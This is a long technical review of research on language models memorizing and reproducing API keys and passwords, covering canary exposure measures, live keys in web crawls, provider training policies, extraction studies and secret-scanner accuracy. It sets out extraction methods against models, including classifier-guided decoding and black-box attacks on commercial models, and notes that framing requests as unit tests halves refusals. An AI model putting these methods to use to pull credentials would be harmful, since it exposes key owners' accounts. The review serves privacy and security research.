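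A key with even one wrong character won't work, but an attacker may be able to correct it. If one of the 35 random characters in a Google key is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 35 × 63 = 2,205 possible keys to try. With two wrong characters, there are about 2.4 million. Tests that count only exact matches can therefore understate the risk. In a worked example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model has a 14% chance of producing the exact text but at least a 36% chance of producing that text or a near match.

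A model can also write convincing keys without having memorized any. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same random string up to 100 times. At first, most of the models learned only which characters the string used, so they predicted it no better than random guessing from those characters. Pythia-1B reached this level after about eight repetitions, then became more accurate as it memorized the order of the characters. A model that has learned only the format of Google keys can write AIza followed by 35 plausible characters, but the result is almost certainly not a key that Google has issued.

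Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorization from good guessing by comparing how a model performs on training text and on similar text it can't have seen. They gave the OLMo 2 32B model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. For very short continuations, it did so on 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just predictable text.

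If a model outputs a complete, real key that is long, random and nowhere in its context, the key almost certainly came from its training data. The chance of guessing the random part of a Google key, for example, is 1 in 2²¹⁰. A password such as "sunshine" is harder to trace to training data, because a model could produce the word without ever having seen it used as a password.

### Why training stores random strings

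Language models read and write text in fragments, which range from single characters to whole words. During training, the model has to predict each fragment from the ones before it. (Engineers call this next-token prediction.) For a string of fragments s₁ to sₙ that follows some context c, the training program computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −Σ log₂ p(sᵢ | c, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

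A model can reduce its loss on ordinary English by learning grammar and facts that also help with other texts. With a random key, that kind of learning helps only with the format. The random part of a Google key still adds 210 bits to the loss, which the model can reduce only by storing that particular key. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) points out that the training objective treats a credential like any other text. The paper considers even high-entropy keys at risk if they recur or appear beside distinctive text, such as a provider's name or the address of its service.

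In experiments by Speicher and colleagues, strings with higher entropy were harder for a model to guess at first but took fewer repetitions to memorize. A key's randomness therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorizing it.

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that even a very small model can store a secret. The researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. Given the words before the number and its first two to four digits, the model could complete the rest. The sentence appeared in the data only once, but the model processed it many times because training made repeated passes over the data. The researchers stopped training before the model began to do worse on new text, so excessive training does not explain the result.

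### Live keys in Common Crawl

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports a search for secrets in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 snapshot, which contained 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, and tested each candidate secret against the service it belonged to. It found 11,908 distinct live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. These totals exclude the strings that failed the test, which were far more numerous.

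Of the live secrets, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had used the same key on several clients' websites. Each time a secret is repeated in the training data, it pushes the weights towards storing that string, while training on other text can weaken what they stored. When Carlini and colleagues measured memorization throughout training, it jumped after each batch that contained their test secret, then mostly declined until the secret appeared again.

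The title of Leon's article overstates what the scan found. Leon acknowledges having no access to proprietary training data, so the scan can't show which of these keys were in DeepSeek's. Developers usually train on only part of a crawl, after filtering it. Many of the keys were in JavaScript or HTML forms, which developers often discard when they extract the readable text from a page. Even if a page with a key does reach the training data, the model may not see the key often enough to memorize it. The scan shows that live keys are present in a common source of training data, and no more than that. (Whether finished models actually reproduce real secrets is a separate matter, which needs tests on the models themselves.)

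### Measuring memorization with canaries

Researchers who want to measure memorization can plant a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data. Because they choose it at random, they know exactly which other values it could have had. Carlini and colleagues rank all these candidates by the probability that the trained model gives them and then calculate the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

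(This score is unrelated to calling a secret "exposed" when somebody copies it to the wrong place.) With a million candidates, log₂(1,000,000) is 19.93, which gives these results:

| Rank of the true secret | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.93 − 0 | 19.93 |
| 1,000 | 19.93 − 9.97 | 9.97 |
| 500,000 | 19.93 − 18.93 | 1.00 |

A model that never saw the secret would rank it about 500,000th on average, so an exposure of about 1 is no evidence of memorization. Each additional point halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try. At rank 1,000, the attacker needs a thousand guesses instead of about half a million. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so scores from tests with different kinds of secrets are hard to compare.

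Even a secret at rank 1 may never appear in an ordinary answer. One of Carlini and colleagues' canaries was "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked this number first among a billion, but it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit after "The random number is", so choosing the most likely digit at each step would have produced the wrong number. An attacker could still have recovered the number with a more systematic search.

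The same paper tested Smart Compose, Google's email completion feature, which was trained on millions of users' messages. The researchers inserted canary phrases between 1 and 10,000 times into training data of billions of word sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of rare canaries, and even 10,000 insertions raised the exposure only to about 10, far too low for the researchers' extraction methods to work. A much smaller translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, fully memorized a canary after four insertions. A raw count, such as the 57,029 copies of the Walk Score key, is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the size of the training data and how the developer trained the model.

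### Secrets in users' prompts

A key that someone pastes into a chat can enter a model's weights only if the provider later trains a model on that conversation. Supervised fine-tuning, a common way to train an existing model further on example conversations, usually calculates the loss only on the assistant's reply. The user's message is masked, so the model receives it as input but isn't trained to predict it. The pasted key can still influence the weights because it affects how the model predicts the reply.

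*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments relevant to part of this problem. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, fine-tuned models on canaries that each contained a code. The code was always in the reply, which the model was trained to predict, and the masked input either showed the code or had it redacted. The researchers then hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it.

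In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' questions, and the codes had four digits. In another, a vision model learned to find items in screenshots, and the codes had letters and digits. The table gives median exposures.

| Model | Code visible in the input | Code redacted from the input | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances | 13.29 |
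| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances | 14.29 |

If the code is visible in the input, the model can predict the reply by copying it, so storing the code would hardly reduce the loss. When the input contained a different code at test time, GPT-OSS-20B copied the new one every time. If the code is redacted, the model can predict it only by memorizing which code goes with which customer. When the input showed the code in an encoded form, such as binary, the scores were generally intermediate.

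These results are fairly reassuring for someone who pastes a key and gets back a script containing it, because the key is already in the prompt when the model writes it. They don't show what happens when the reply omits the key, since every canary had its code in the reply. They also wouldn't apply if a provider trained on whole conversations without masking, because the model would then have to predict the pasted key like any other text.

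*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a secret that appears only in the input. They fine-tuned models on medical and financial documents in which people's names appeared in the inputs but not in the target outputs. In one test on hospital discharge summaries, they gave a small Llama model the text before a name and the name's first letter. The original model completed 25 names correctly and the fine-tuned model 91, but each model's correct completions included only 15 different names. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed fewer names correctly after fine-tuning, 48 compared with 83 before. A name's frequency in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the small model produced it.

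This is weak evidence that masked secrets leak. Names are partly guessable, as the original models' scores show, and fine-tuning may simply teach a model which names are common in German hospital records. A random key that appeared only in a user's message would be a much better test, but neither study tried one.

The canary scores also can't be converted into a risk for real keys. When 64 canaries appeared 64 times each, they made up 41% of GPT-OSS-20B's training examples, a far larger share than real secrets would. The scores also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. Redacted codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early and 13.29 if they came late. When the researchers gradually reduced the size of the weight adjustments, as developers often do, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues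 make no claim about absolute risk and warn that other prompts might extract more.

### Which conversations providers train on

The major providers treat personal and business accounts differently.

| Provider | May use for training | Does not use by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and the API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts, if the user's setting allows it | Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API |
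| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise |

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Codex has a separate setting for training on the wider contents of a coding environment, and the main ChatGPT opt-out does not change it. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

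In 2025, Anthropic began asking its personal users whether it could train on their data. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* sets a retention period of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. Anthropic presents the change as a choice for users, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for a safety review whatever the user chose, including to train models for its safeguards team. The same document excludes raw content from MCP servers and other connectors from training unless it is copied into the conversation.

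GitHub started training AI models on Copilot data on April 24, 2026. The data includes inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers.

A company account is therefore safer for developers in this respect than a personal one. But these policies only determine what a provider may use. They don't show how many pasted keys reach a training run, or whether the provider masks users' messages when it trains on them.

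### Filtering and deduplication

A developer can remove secrets from the data before training. OpenAI writes that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Neither description mentions credentials specifically or gives the share of secrets that gets through.

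OpenAI has published a small model that marks personal data and secrets in text so that software can redact them, which could help keep secrets out of training data. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) recommend it as one layer of protection and state that it does not guarantee anonymity.

Incomplete filtering could make memorization worse. If a filter removes a key from a user's message but misses it in the model's reply, the model is trained to produce a key that it can no longer copy from the message. This condition led to strong memorization in the canary experiments. The same could happen if a provider excludes a tool's output but keeps a reply that quotes a key from it. A filter should therefore remove every copy of a key from a conversation, or discard the conversation.

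Deduplication removes repeated text, and earlier studies cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it reduces memorization. But removing duplicate pages would leave many copies of the Walk Score key, because pages on 1,871 subdomains presumably differ in their other text. To remove those copies, the developer would have to look for strings that repeat across pages. Neither method would remove the 37% of live secrets that Truffle Security found on only one page.

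### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ in one example, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model. The training program calculates the weight adjustment for each example separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. The strength of the protection is described by two numbers, ε and δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, including an example can raise the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

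Carlini and colleagues found that common techniques against overfitting did not prevent memorization and that only differential privacy eliminated it, though it reduced performance somewhat. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (December 2025), Catal, Rani and Gall tested the method on code. They fine-tuned six code models on 25 GitHub repositories, with and without differential privacy, then gave each model the first halves of 3,000 training snippets and checked whether it could complete the rest.

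Training with differential privacy sharply reduced memorization. Even at ε = 10, the memorization rate for software licences, the content memorized most often, fell by about 70%. The private models were somewhat worse at predicting new code, but training time, energy use and scores on programming tests did not change significantly.

The evidence that the models program just as well is weaker than it sounds. With six models, the lowest p-value possible in the statistical test that Catal and colleagues used is 0.031, and only if all six change in the same direction. If five models had got worse and one had improved slightly, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also trained only small add-ons to the models, on data they had already deduplicated, and did not test secrets as a separate category.

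Szep and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance in one case. On 2,553 pathology reports, differential privacy with ε = 6 lowered a model's score for extracting information from 0.86 to 0.55, although hardly any names had leaked without it. On the much larger set of discharge summaries, the score fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. However, with a one-letter hint, 50 names were recovered from the 8-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy and 48 from the one trained without it.

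Differential privacy also protects repeated secrets less well. Catal and colleagues applied it to individual snippets, so if the same key appears in k snippets, the effective ε grows to about kε. With ε = 1 and 20 copies, the factor e^(kε) is roughly 485 million, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. Deduplication is more useful for a key with many copies, while differential privacy is better suited to a password that somebody made up and published once, which a pattern-based filter and deduplication would probably both miss.

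## When models reproduce real secrets

A model reproduces a secret when its answer contains a real secret from its training data that appears nowhere in its context. Two other kinds of output look the same. A model can invent a key with the right prefix, length and characters, but that no service issued. It can also copy a secret from its context, such as a configuration file that a coding agent has opened. Copying may also be a serious leak, but it isn't evidence that the secret is in the weights.

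In most extraction experiments, researchers could match only a minority of the plausible keys to real ones. A count of "extracted keys" therefore means little unless researchers also explain how they checked them.

### How researchers check a key

To rule out copying, researchers remove the secret from the prompt and make sure the model can't fetch it with a tool. They can then separate memorized keys from invented ones in three ways.

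The most common way to check whether a model has reproduced a real key is to search public code for the complete string. GitHub stands in for the training data, which most companies don't publish. Researchers can also send a harmless request to the service that issued the key and see whether it is accepted, though many avoid this for ethical reasons. They can look for signs of memorization in the probabilities the model gave to each fragment of the key, but commercial model services usually return only text.

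| Output | Full match in public code | Accepted by the service | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized secret | Yes, unless the source was private or has disappeared | Only if still live | High after the first few fragments |
| Invented key | Almost never | Almost never | Lower and more scattered |
| Secret copied from context | Only if it is also public | Only if still live | Probably high |

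### Why a full match is not luck

The random part of a Google key has 210 bits of entropy, so the chance that at least one invented key matches a known key is at most

(number of guesses × number of known keys) / 2²¹⁰.

With a million known keys, a single guess has a chance of about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ of matching one, and a billion different guesses raise it to 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Because Google picked each key at random without regard to the model, these odds hold for any pattern of guessing unless the model has information about the keys. According to *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Google keys actually begin with AIzaSy, which would leave 33 random characters, or 198 bits. The chance for a billion guesses would then be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is still practically zero.

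The match has to cover the whole key, because short matches can occur by chance. A million Google keys contain 32 million four-character sequences, and only 16.8 million different ones are possible, so any given sequence will probably appear in at least one key.

The calculation also assumes that the known keys did not come from the model. Suppose a developer asks a model for sample code, gets an invented key as filler and publishes it with the code. A later search for that key will find an exact match, even though the key never worked. This problem matters more as models write more of the code on GitHub. Researchers can rule it out by checking that the key works, or by showing that somebody published it before the model existed.

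If a model outputs a password such as "sunshine", a match with its training data doesn't show that the model memorized it. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing two models. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary code in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to a model that had trained on certain functions and to an earlier version from before that stage of training. On one set of Python functions, the later model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word and the earlier one 1.2%, so most of the matches did not depend on the extra training. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial model unless the company gives them a suitable earlier version.

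### Early studies of Copilot

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered GitHub Copilot. They wrote prompts designed to draw out personal information, filtered the answers automatically and searched GitHub for what remained. They read the answers that had few matches, since a string that appears in thousands of files is unlikely to be anyone's secret. About 8% of the prompts (43) led to a leak.

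The categories for these 43 items included names, addresses, medical records and dates of birth as well as passwords and private keys. Generic requests produced an apparent leak with a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.26 for prompts that supplied context or the beginning of the answer. When a search for a string found nothing, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had invented it or the owner had deleted the source.

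In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed credentials from GitHub files and had two coding assistants fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 strings that passed the format filters, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. The researchers found 200 of the Copilot strings (7.4%) and 18 of the CodeWhisperer strings (14%) on GitHub. When they tested keys, only two worked, and both were example test keys from Stripe's documentation.

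The experiment therefore showed that the assistants had memorized strings from public code, but it didn't produce a working key that protected anything. Some of the other 2,502 Copilot strings may have been real keys from files that had since disappeared, so 200 is a minimum.

### Four traits of memorized keys

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment, in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. They used open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They collected 25,353 public files containing one of six types of credential and set aside 1,200, 200 for each type, for a final test. To make a prompt, they cut a file off just after the credential's fixed prefix and kept up to seven of the preceding lines.

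They then used 2,400 other files to study how one model, StarCoder2-15B, completes real and invented credentials. They counted a credential as real if the service accepted it or if GitHub contained it as more than a usage example. A comparison of 311 real and 311 invented credentials revealed four differences:

- **Rising confidence.** The model is unsure about the first few fragments of a real key, then quickly becomes confident. By the tenth step, the fragments of the 100 real Google keys had probabilities above 0.9.
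- **Higher probabilities overall.** At the same step, many fragments of invented keys had probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.
- **A clearer first choice.** In a real key, the chosen fragment usually has a large lead over the next most likely one.
- **Less repetition.** Invented keys often fall into a loop of repeated characters, so their measured entropy drops as they get longer.

The first trait is consistent with how memorization works. Many keys share a prefix, but after a few more characters only one memorized key still matches, and the model can reproduce the rest of it.

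Nie and colleagues combined the four measures in a small classifier and used it to steer the model's choice at each step towards fragments that looked like part of a real key. They also blocked characters that the credential's format does not allow. They applied this method to five models, with 1,200 prompts each.

| Model | Plausible credentials | Real credentials |
|---|---|---|
| StableCode-3B | 509 | 95 |
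| CodeGen2.5-7B | 615 | 199 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 467 | 214 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 698 | 358 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 395 | 210 |
| Total | 2,684 | 1,076 |

The new method found 1,076, compared with 230 for Huang and colleagues' method on the same models. But standard beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial answers at each step, found 845. Without the classifier, the new method found 907, so the four traits added only 169. They are more useful for describing memorized keys than for extracting them.

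#### What the 1,076 credentials were

The total is a sum over five models, so a credential that several models reproduced counts more than once. The most common type was the Stripe test key, which gives access only to test data. Three of the other types are identifiers rather than complete secrets. A Google OAuth client ID is public by design, and the Tencent and Alibaba strings are key IDs that an attacker would need to pair with a separate secret. Only the Google API keys and the Slack addresses for posting messages could be useful to an attacker by themselves, and the models produced few real Slack addresses.

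Some of the Stripe keys may have been public examples from Stripe's documentation rather than real secrets. Nie and colleagues describe excluding usage examples when they relied on a GitHub search, but they counted a key as real as soon as it passed a check with the service. In the earlier study of Copilot, keys from Stripe's documentation had passed such a check.

In a follow-up test with eight other types of credential, the same five models produced 81 real credentials from 4,000 prompts, or 2%, compared with 18% in the main test. They produced none for five of the eight types, including GitHub tokens. However, 47 of the 81 were Stripe live keys, which can control a real account unless they have been revoked. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of these keys still worked.

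Probabilities can't distinguish a memorized secret from a memorized placeholder either. DeepSeek-Coder had memorized an example key from Tencent, and the classifier mistook fragments of that key for parts of a real secret. This is partly why only 47% of the fragments it labelled as real in that model's output came from real secrets.

The biggest limitation is that every prompt came from a file already known to contain a credential. This is a sensible way to measure memorization, because it recreates the conditions under which the model probably saw the key. But because the researchers already had each key, the 18% does not estimate how likely a prompt from someone without the keys is to reveal a secret.

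### Commercial models in 2026

An attacker who wants keys from a commercial model normally sees only its answers. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (September 2026) describes a method for this situation. The researchers query the target model with variations of code that calls an online service and keep the answers that are in the right format. They train a small local model on those answers, use it to generate many more candidates, and discard the repetitive ones.

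In a first, controlled test of the method, the researchers created 100 keys for each of five services, paired them with code samples and trained three open models on the result. The keys had never been public, so any match had to come from this training. Asking the three models directly recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 of every 100 keys, while the new method recovered 35, 35 and 49. The prompts were altered versions of the training text, so the attacker didn't need the exact text, though larger alterations generally lowered the share of genuine keys.

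Most of the candidates were still wrong. With small alterations, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were genuine, but only 2.4% of the plausible OpenAI keys were. These models had been deliberately trained on the keys shortly before the test. A commercial model would presumably be less accurate, since any key it was trained on would be a tiny part of an enormous collection of text.

The researchers then turned to deployed models and published six recovered keys with the middle characters hidden.

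| Model | Keys shown | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-27B | 3 | DeepSeek (2), Google (1) |
| GPT-Codex 5.3 | 1 | DeepSeek |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | DeepSeek |

A GitHub search found a public match for every key. A DeepSeek key is 35 characters long, according to the paper. Even if 32 of those were random hexadecimal digits, the key would have 128 bits of entropy, far too many for a model to guess it by chance. The matches are therefore good evidence that commercial models can still output strings from public code.

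The six keys are much weaker evidence about how often this happens. The paper calls them "representative" but gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate for the deployed models. Six keys from 20 attempts would be far more worrying than six from a million. The researchers did not test the keys with the services, again for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether any were live. The paper also doesn't describe the files where the matches appeared, so some of the keys could be placeholders or examples.

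The origin of the keys is less certain than in the controlled test. The paper doesn't state whether the deployed systems could search the web. If they could, they may have copied the keys from their context. The keys could also have come from the local models, which were trained on public code. The paper describes the commercial models as returning the keys, which suggests that the keys came directly from those models' answers, but confirming this would require a full log of the queries. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the test.

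### Keys in generated tests

Programmers often ask models to write unit tests, short programs that check whether a function works. A test needs sample inputs, so a model asked to test a login function has to supply a password. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether these inputs include real personal data and secrets. They had three GPT models and two DeepSeek models write functions that handle such data, and then tests for those functions.

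A second language model discarded implausible values. The researchers searched GitHub for the rest, kept those with 1 to 100 matches, and read the matching files to exclude test data and fictional examples. For secret keys, they confirmed an average of 8 leaks per 400 planned test cases for the GPT models and 6 for the DeepSeek models. For passwords, the averages per 800 planned test cases were 12.7 for the GPT models and 6 for the DeepSeek models.

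The figures for keys are more convincing than those for passwords, because two people can easily choose the same password. Even for keys, Ge and colleagues sometimes searched for only a distinctive part of the value, and a partial match is weaker evidence than a full one.

A model could also have copied personal data from its prompt instead of recalling it from training. To make the prompts realistic, the researchers had added fragments of known personal data, including fragments of leaks confirmed in earlier runs. When they removed this material, they still recovered about 58% of the confirmed leaks, so copying can't explain most of them. That percentage covers all types of personal data, and the share for keys alone could be different.

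The models also refused less often when asked to write tests, declining 35% of requests in the full procedure but 70% when the researchers left out the test-writing step. A provider that measures leakage only by asking for secrets directly will therefore underestimate it.

| Experiment | Plausible credentials | Confirmed as real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7.4% |
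| Huang and colleagues, CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% |
| Nie and colleagues, main test | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40% |
| Nie and colleagues, eight other types | 1,139 | 81 | 7.1% |
| Ge and colleagues, keys from GPT models | 181 per model | 8 per model | 4.4% |
| Ge and colleagues, keys from DeepSeek models | 302 per model | 6 per model | 2.0% |

The definitions of "plausible" and "real" vary, so small differences in the last column are not meaningful. Still, outside Nie and colleagues' main test, at least 86% of the plausible credentials had no confirmed match.

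### What an attacker gains

If a key is on GitHub, an attacker can find it there without a model, and searching yields far more keys. Truffle Security's scan of public repositories found 543,699 working keys, while the September 2026 paper shows six from commercial models, none of them tested. A search also returns the surrounding file, which may name the owner and contain the other half of a two-part credential. A model may return only the string, and the attacker then has to work out whether it is real.

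Every key that researchers confirmed through a GitHub match was still public when they looked. An attacker who needs the leaking file to build the prompt gains nothing, because the file already contains the key. This is a strong reason not to worry about the keys in these experiments.

The argument is weaker for keys whose source has disappeared. Suppose a developer publishes a key by mistake, then deletes the repository without rotating the key. A search of GitHub may no longer find the key, but a model that memorized it can still produce it. An attacker could confirm that the key works by trying it with the service, without needing a public match. If one in 20 candidate keys were real, these tests would be easy to automate, although the service might notice many failed attempts.

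The experiments could easily miss such a key, because a researcher who relies on GitHub to confirm keys would count it as unconfirmed, along with the invented ones. Nie et al. and Ge et al. both describe their totals as lower bounds for this reason. The keys most likely to go uncounted are also the ones for which a model would be most useful to a thief.

Deleting a key from GitHub doesn't always remove it from public view, because copies can remain in forks, web archives and code collected for training. An attacker with access to one of these can scan it for every key at once instead of extracting keys from a model one at a time. The model offers an advantage only if no accessible copy remains, and nobody has measured how many live keys meet that condition.

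Private training data is the more serious exception. Meeus and colleagues note that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions, which no public search engine covers. The September 2026 paper also cites a user's complaint that ZCode, a coding tool, uploaded complete project histories to the cloud without clear consent. These histories could contain keys that the developer had deleted from the current files. The complaint is unverified, and it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the data.

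The model might be an outsider's only way to get a key that exists solely in private training data. But a model is less likely to memorize a key that somebody pasted only once, especially if the provider masks users' messages during training. None of these experiments recovered a real secret from users' private data, and a GitHub search could not have confirmed one because it would have no public match.

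A provider could investigate this directly because it has the training data. It could select real keys from users' sessions, remove them from the prompts and count how often the finished model completes them. The owner of a key could run a smaller version of the test, preferably after rotating the key, since the prompts would expose part of it. One complete match would be nearly conclusive if the key had never been public and the model had no other access to it. Finding no match would be much less informative, because a different prompt might still succeed.

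## How well pattern-based detection works, and what disguise does to it

Researchers use secret scanners to count leaked secrets, and companies use them to stop leaks. How well a scanner works depends mostly on the secret. A key with a fixed prefix, pasted by accident, is easy to detect. A password that a person chose is much harder, and a secret that someone has deliberately rewritten may be impossible to detect.

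### The steps of a scan

A typical scanner or DLP filter starts with format rules, most of which are regular expressions, a compact notation for character patterns. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, quote a rule for Stripe keys that matches "sk_live_", or one of three similar prefixes, followed by 10 to 32 letters or digits.

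Some services issue keys without a prefix. The rule for the fitness app Strava matches any string of 40 lower-case letters and digits, which includes Git commit IDs. The scanner therefore reports a match only if the keyword "strava" appears within 40 characters of it. Keyword checks can still let false matches through. A TruffleHog rule for GitLab tokens matched "add-a-file-using-the-" in the address of a help page because "gitlab" was nearby.

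Many scanners also require a minimum entropy, estimated from how often each character occurs. In an example from Basak and colleagues, "ThisIsAReallyLongString" and a random-looking string of 47 letters and digits score within 0.03 bits per character of each other, so no sensible threshold would separate them. Short strings are a bigger problem because a string of L characters can score at most log₂(L) bits per character. A threshold of 3.5 therefore excludes everything shorter than 12 characters, including many passwords.

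The scanner then tries to remove placeholders, for example by discarding strings that contain "test" or repeat one character. These filters often miss obvious placeholders, such as "sk_live_" followed by a row of ones, which the Stripe rule also matches. But stricter filters can discard real secrets. GitHub engineers Ozturkler and Fu (2026) write in *GitHub's model for secret detection* that "each exception risks hiding a real secret". GitGuardian's scanner skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was the fourth most common type of file with real secrets in Basak and colleagues' test data.

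Some scanners can also send a request to the service that issued a secret to check whether the secret works. GitHub (2026) added such a check for npm tokens in March. These checks remove nearly all the placeholders. In the study of 10 million websites, checking validity cut about 2 million candidates to 1,748. But a scanner can't test a password without knowing which account and server it belongs to.

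Finally, the filter blocks the text, masks the secret or reports it. Blocking can prevent the exposure, but a false alarm interrupts someone's work. A mistaken report is less disruptive, but a correct one may come some time after the secret was exposed.

A filter can run at several points, and each has its own blind spots.

| Where the filter runs | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
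| Before a prompt leaves the user's machine | The model's provider receiving a pasted secret | An agent's tools reading a secret later, unless the filter also checks tool output |
| On the model's output | The secret reaching a user, a file or another agent | The provider receiving it |
| When a developer commits or publishes code | The secret entering the project's public history | Copies in the model's context and in logs |
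| Where traffic leaves a company's network | The secret reaching an outside server | Copies inside the company, and leaks in traffic the filter can't decrypt |

Coding agents can also scan code for secrets before committing it, using a tool that GitHub added in March 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The agent sends the code to GitHub's scanner through MCP and gets back the location of any secrets. The scan runs only if the user's prompt or instructions ask for it, so it is easy to forget.

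### Why most alerts can be wrong

Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real secrets it reports. A scanner can have high recall and still produce mostly false alarms, because secrets are rare.

Suppose a company's employees send a million prompts, and 0.1% of them contain a secret. The company's filter catches 80% of the prompts that contain a secret and wrongly flags 1% of the prompts without one.

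| | Secret | No secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| No alert | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |

The precision is 800 / 10,790, or 7.4%. A reviewer has to read more than 13 alerts, on average, to find one secret, and the filter still misses 200 secrets. These numbers are invented, but researchers who checked pattern matches in ChatGPT conversations by hand found a similar precision of 8%.

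Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 44%. Precision also depends on what the filter scans. About 1.1% of the public copies of Claude Code's settings file contained a secret, and the original imaginary filter would have a precision of 47% on those copies. A company therefore can't assume that a vendor's published precision will apply to its own prompts.

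Basak and colleagues cite Chess and McGraw's warning that a high rate of false alarms can make people stop using a tool, which then catches no problems.

### Accuracy on labelled datasets

To measure recall, researchers need text in which they already know where the secrets are. *SecretBench* (2023) provides 97,479 candidate strings from 818 public GitHub repositories. Two researchers labelled the candidates by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets, of which 4,457 were distinct.

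Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on these repositories. The recall figures below give the share of distinct secrets each scanner found at least once in the right repository. The last column excludes private keys and is calculated from their results by category.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall | Recall without private keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 69% |
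| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% | 49% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Commercial X (unnamed vendor) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 33% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 36% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% | 10% |
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 42% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 11% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | 19% |

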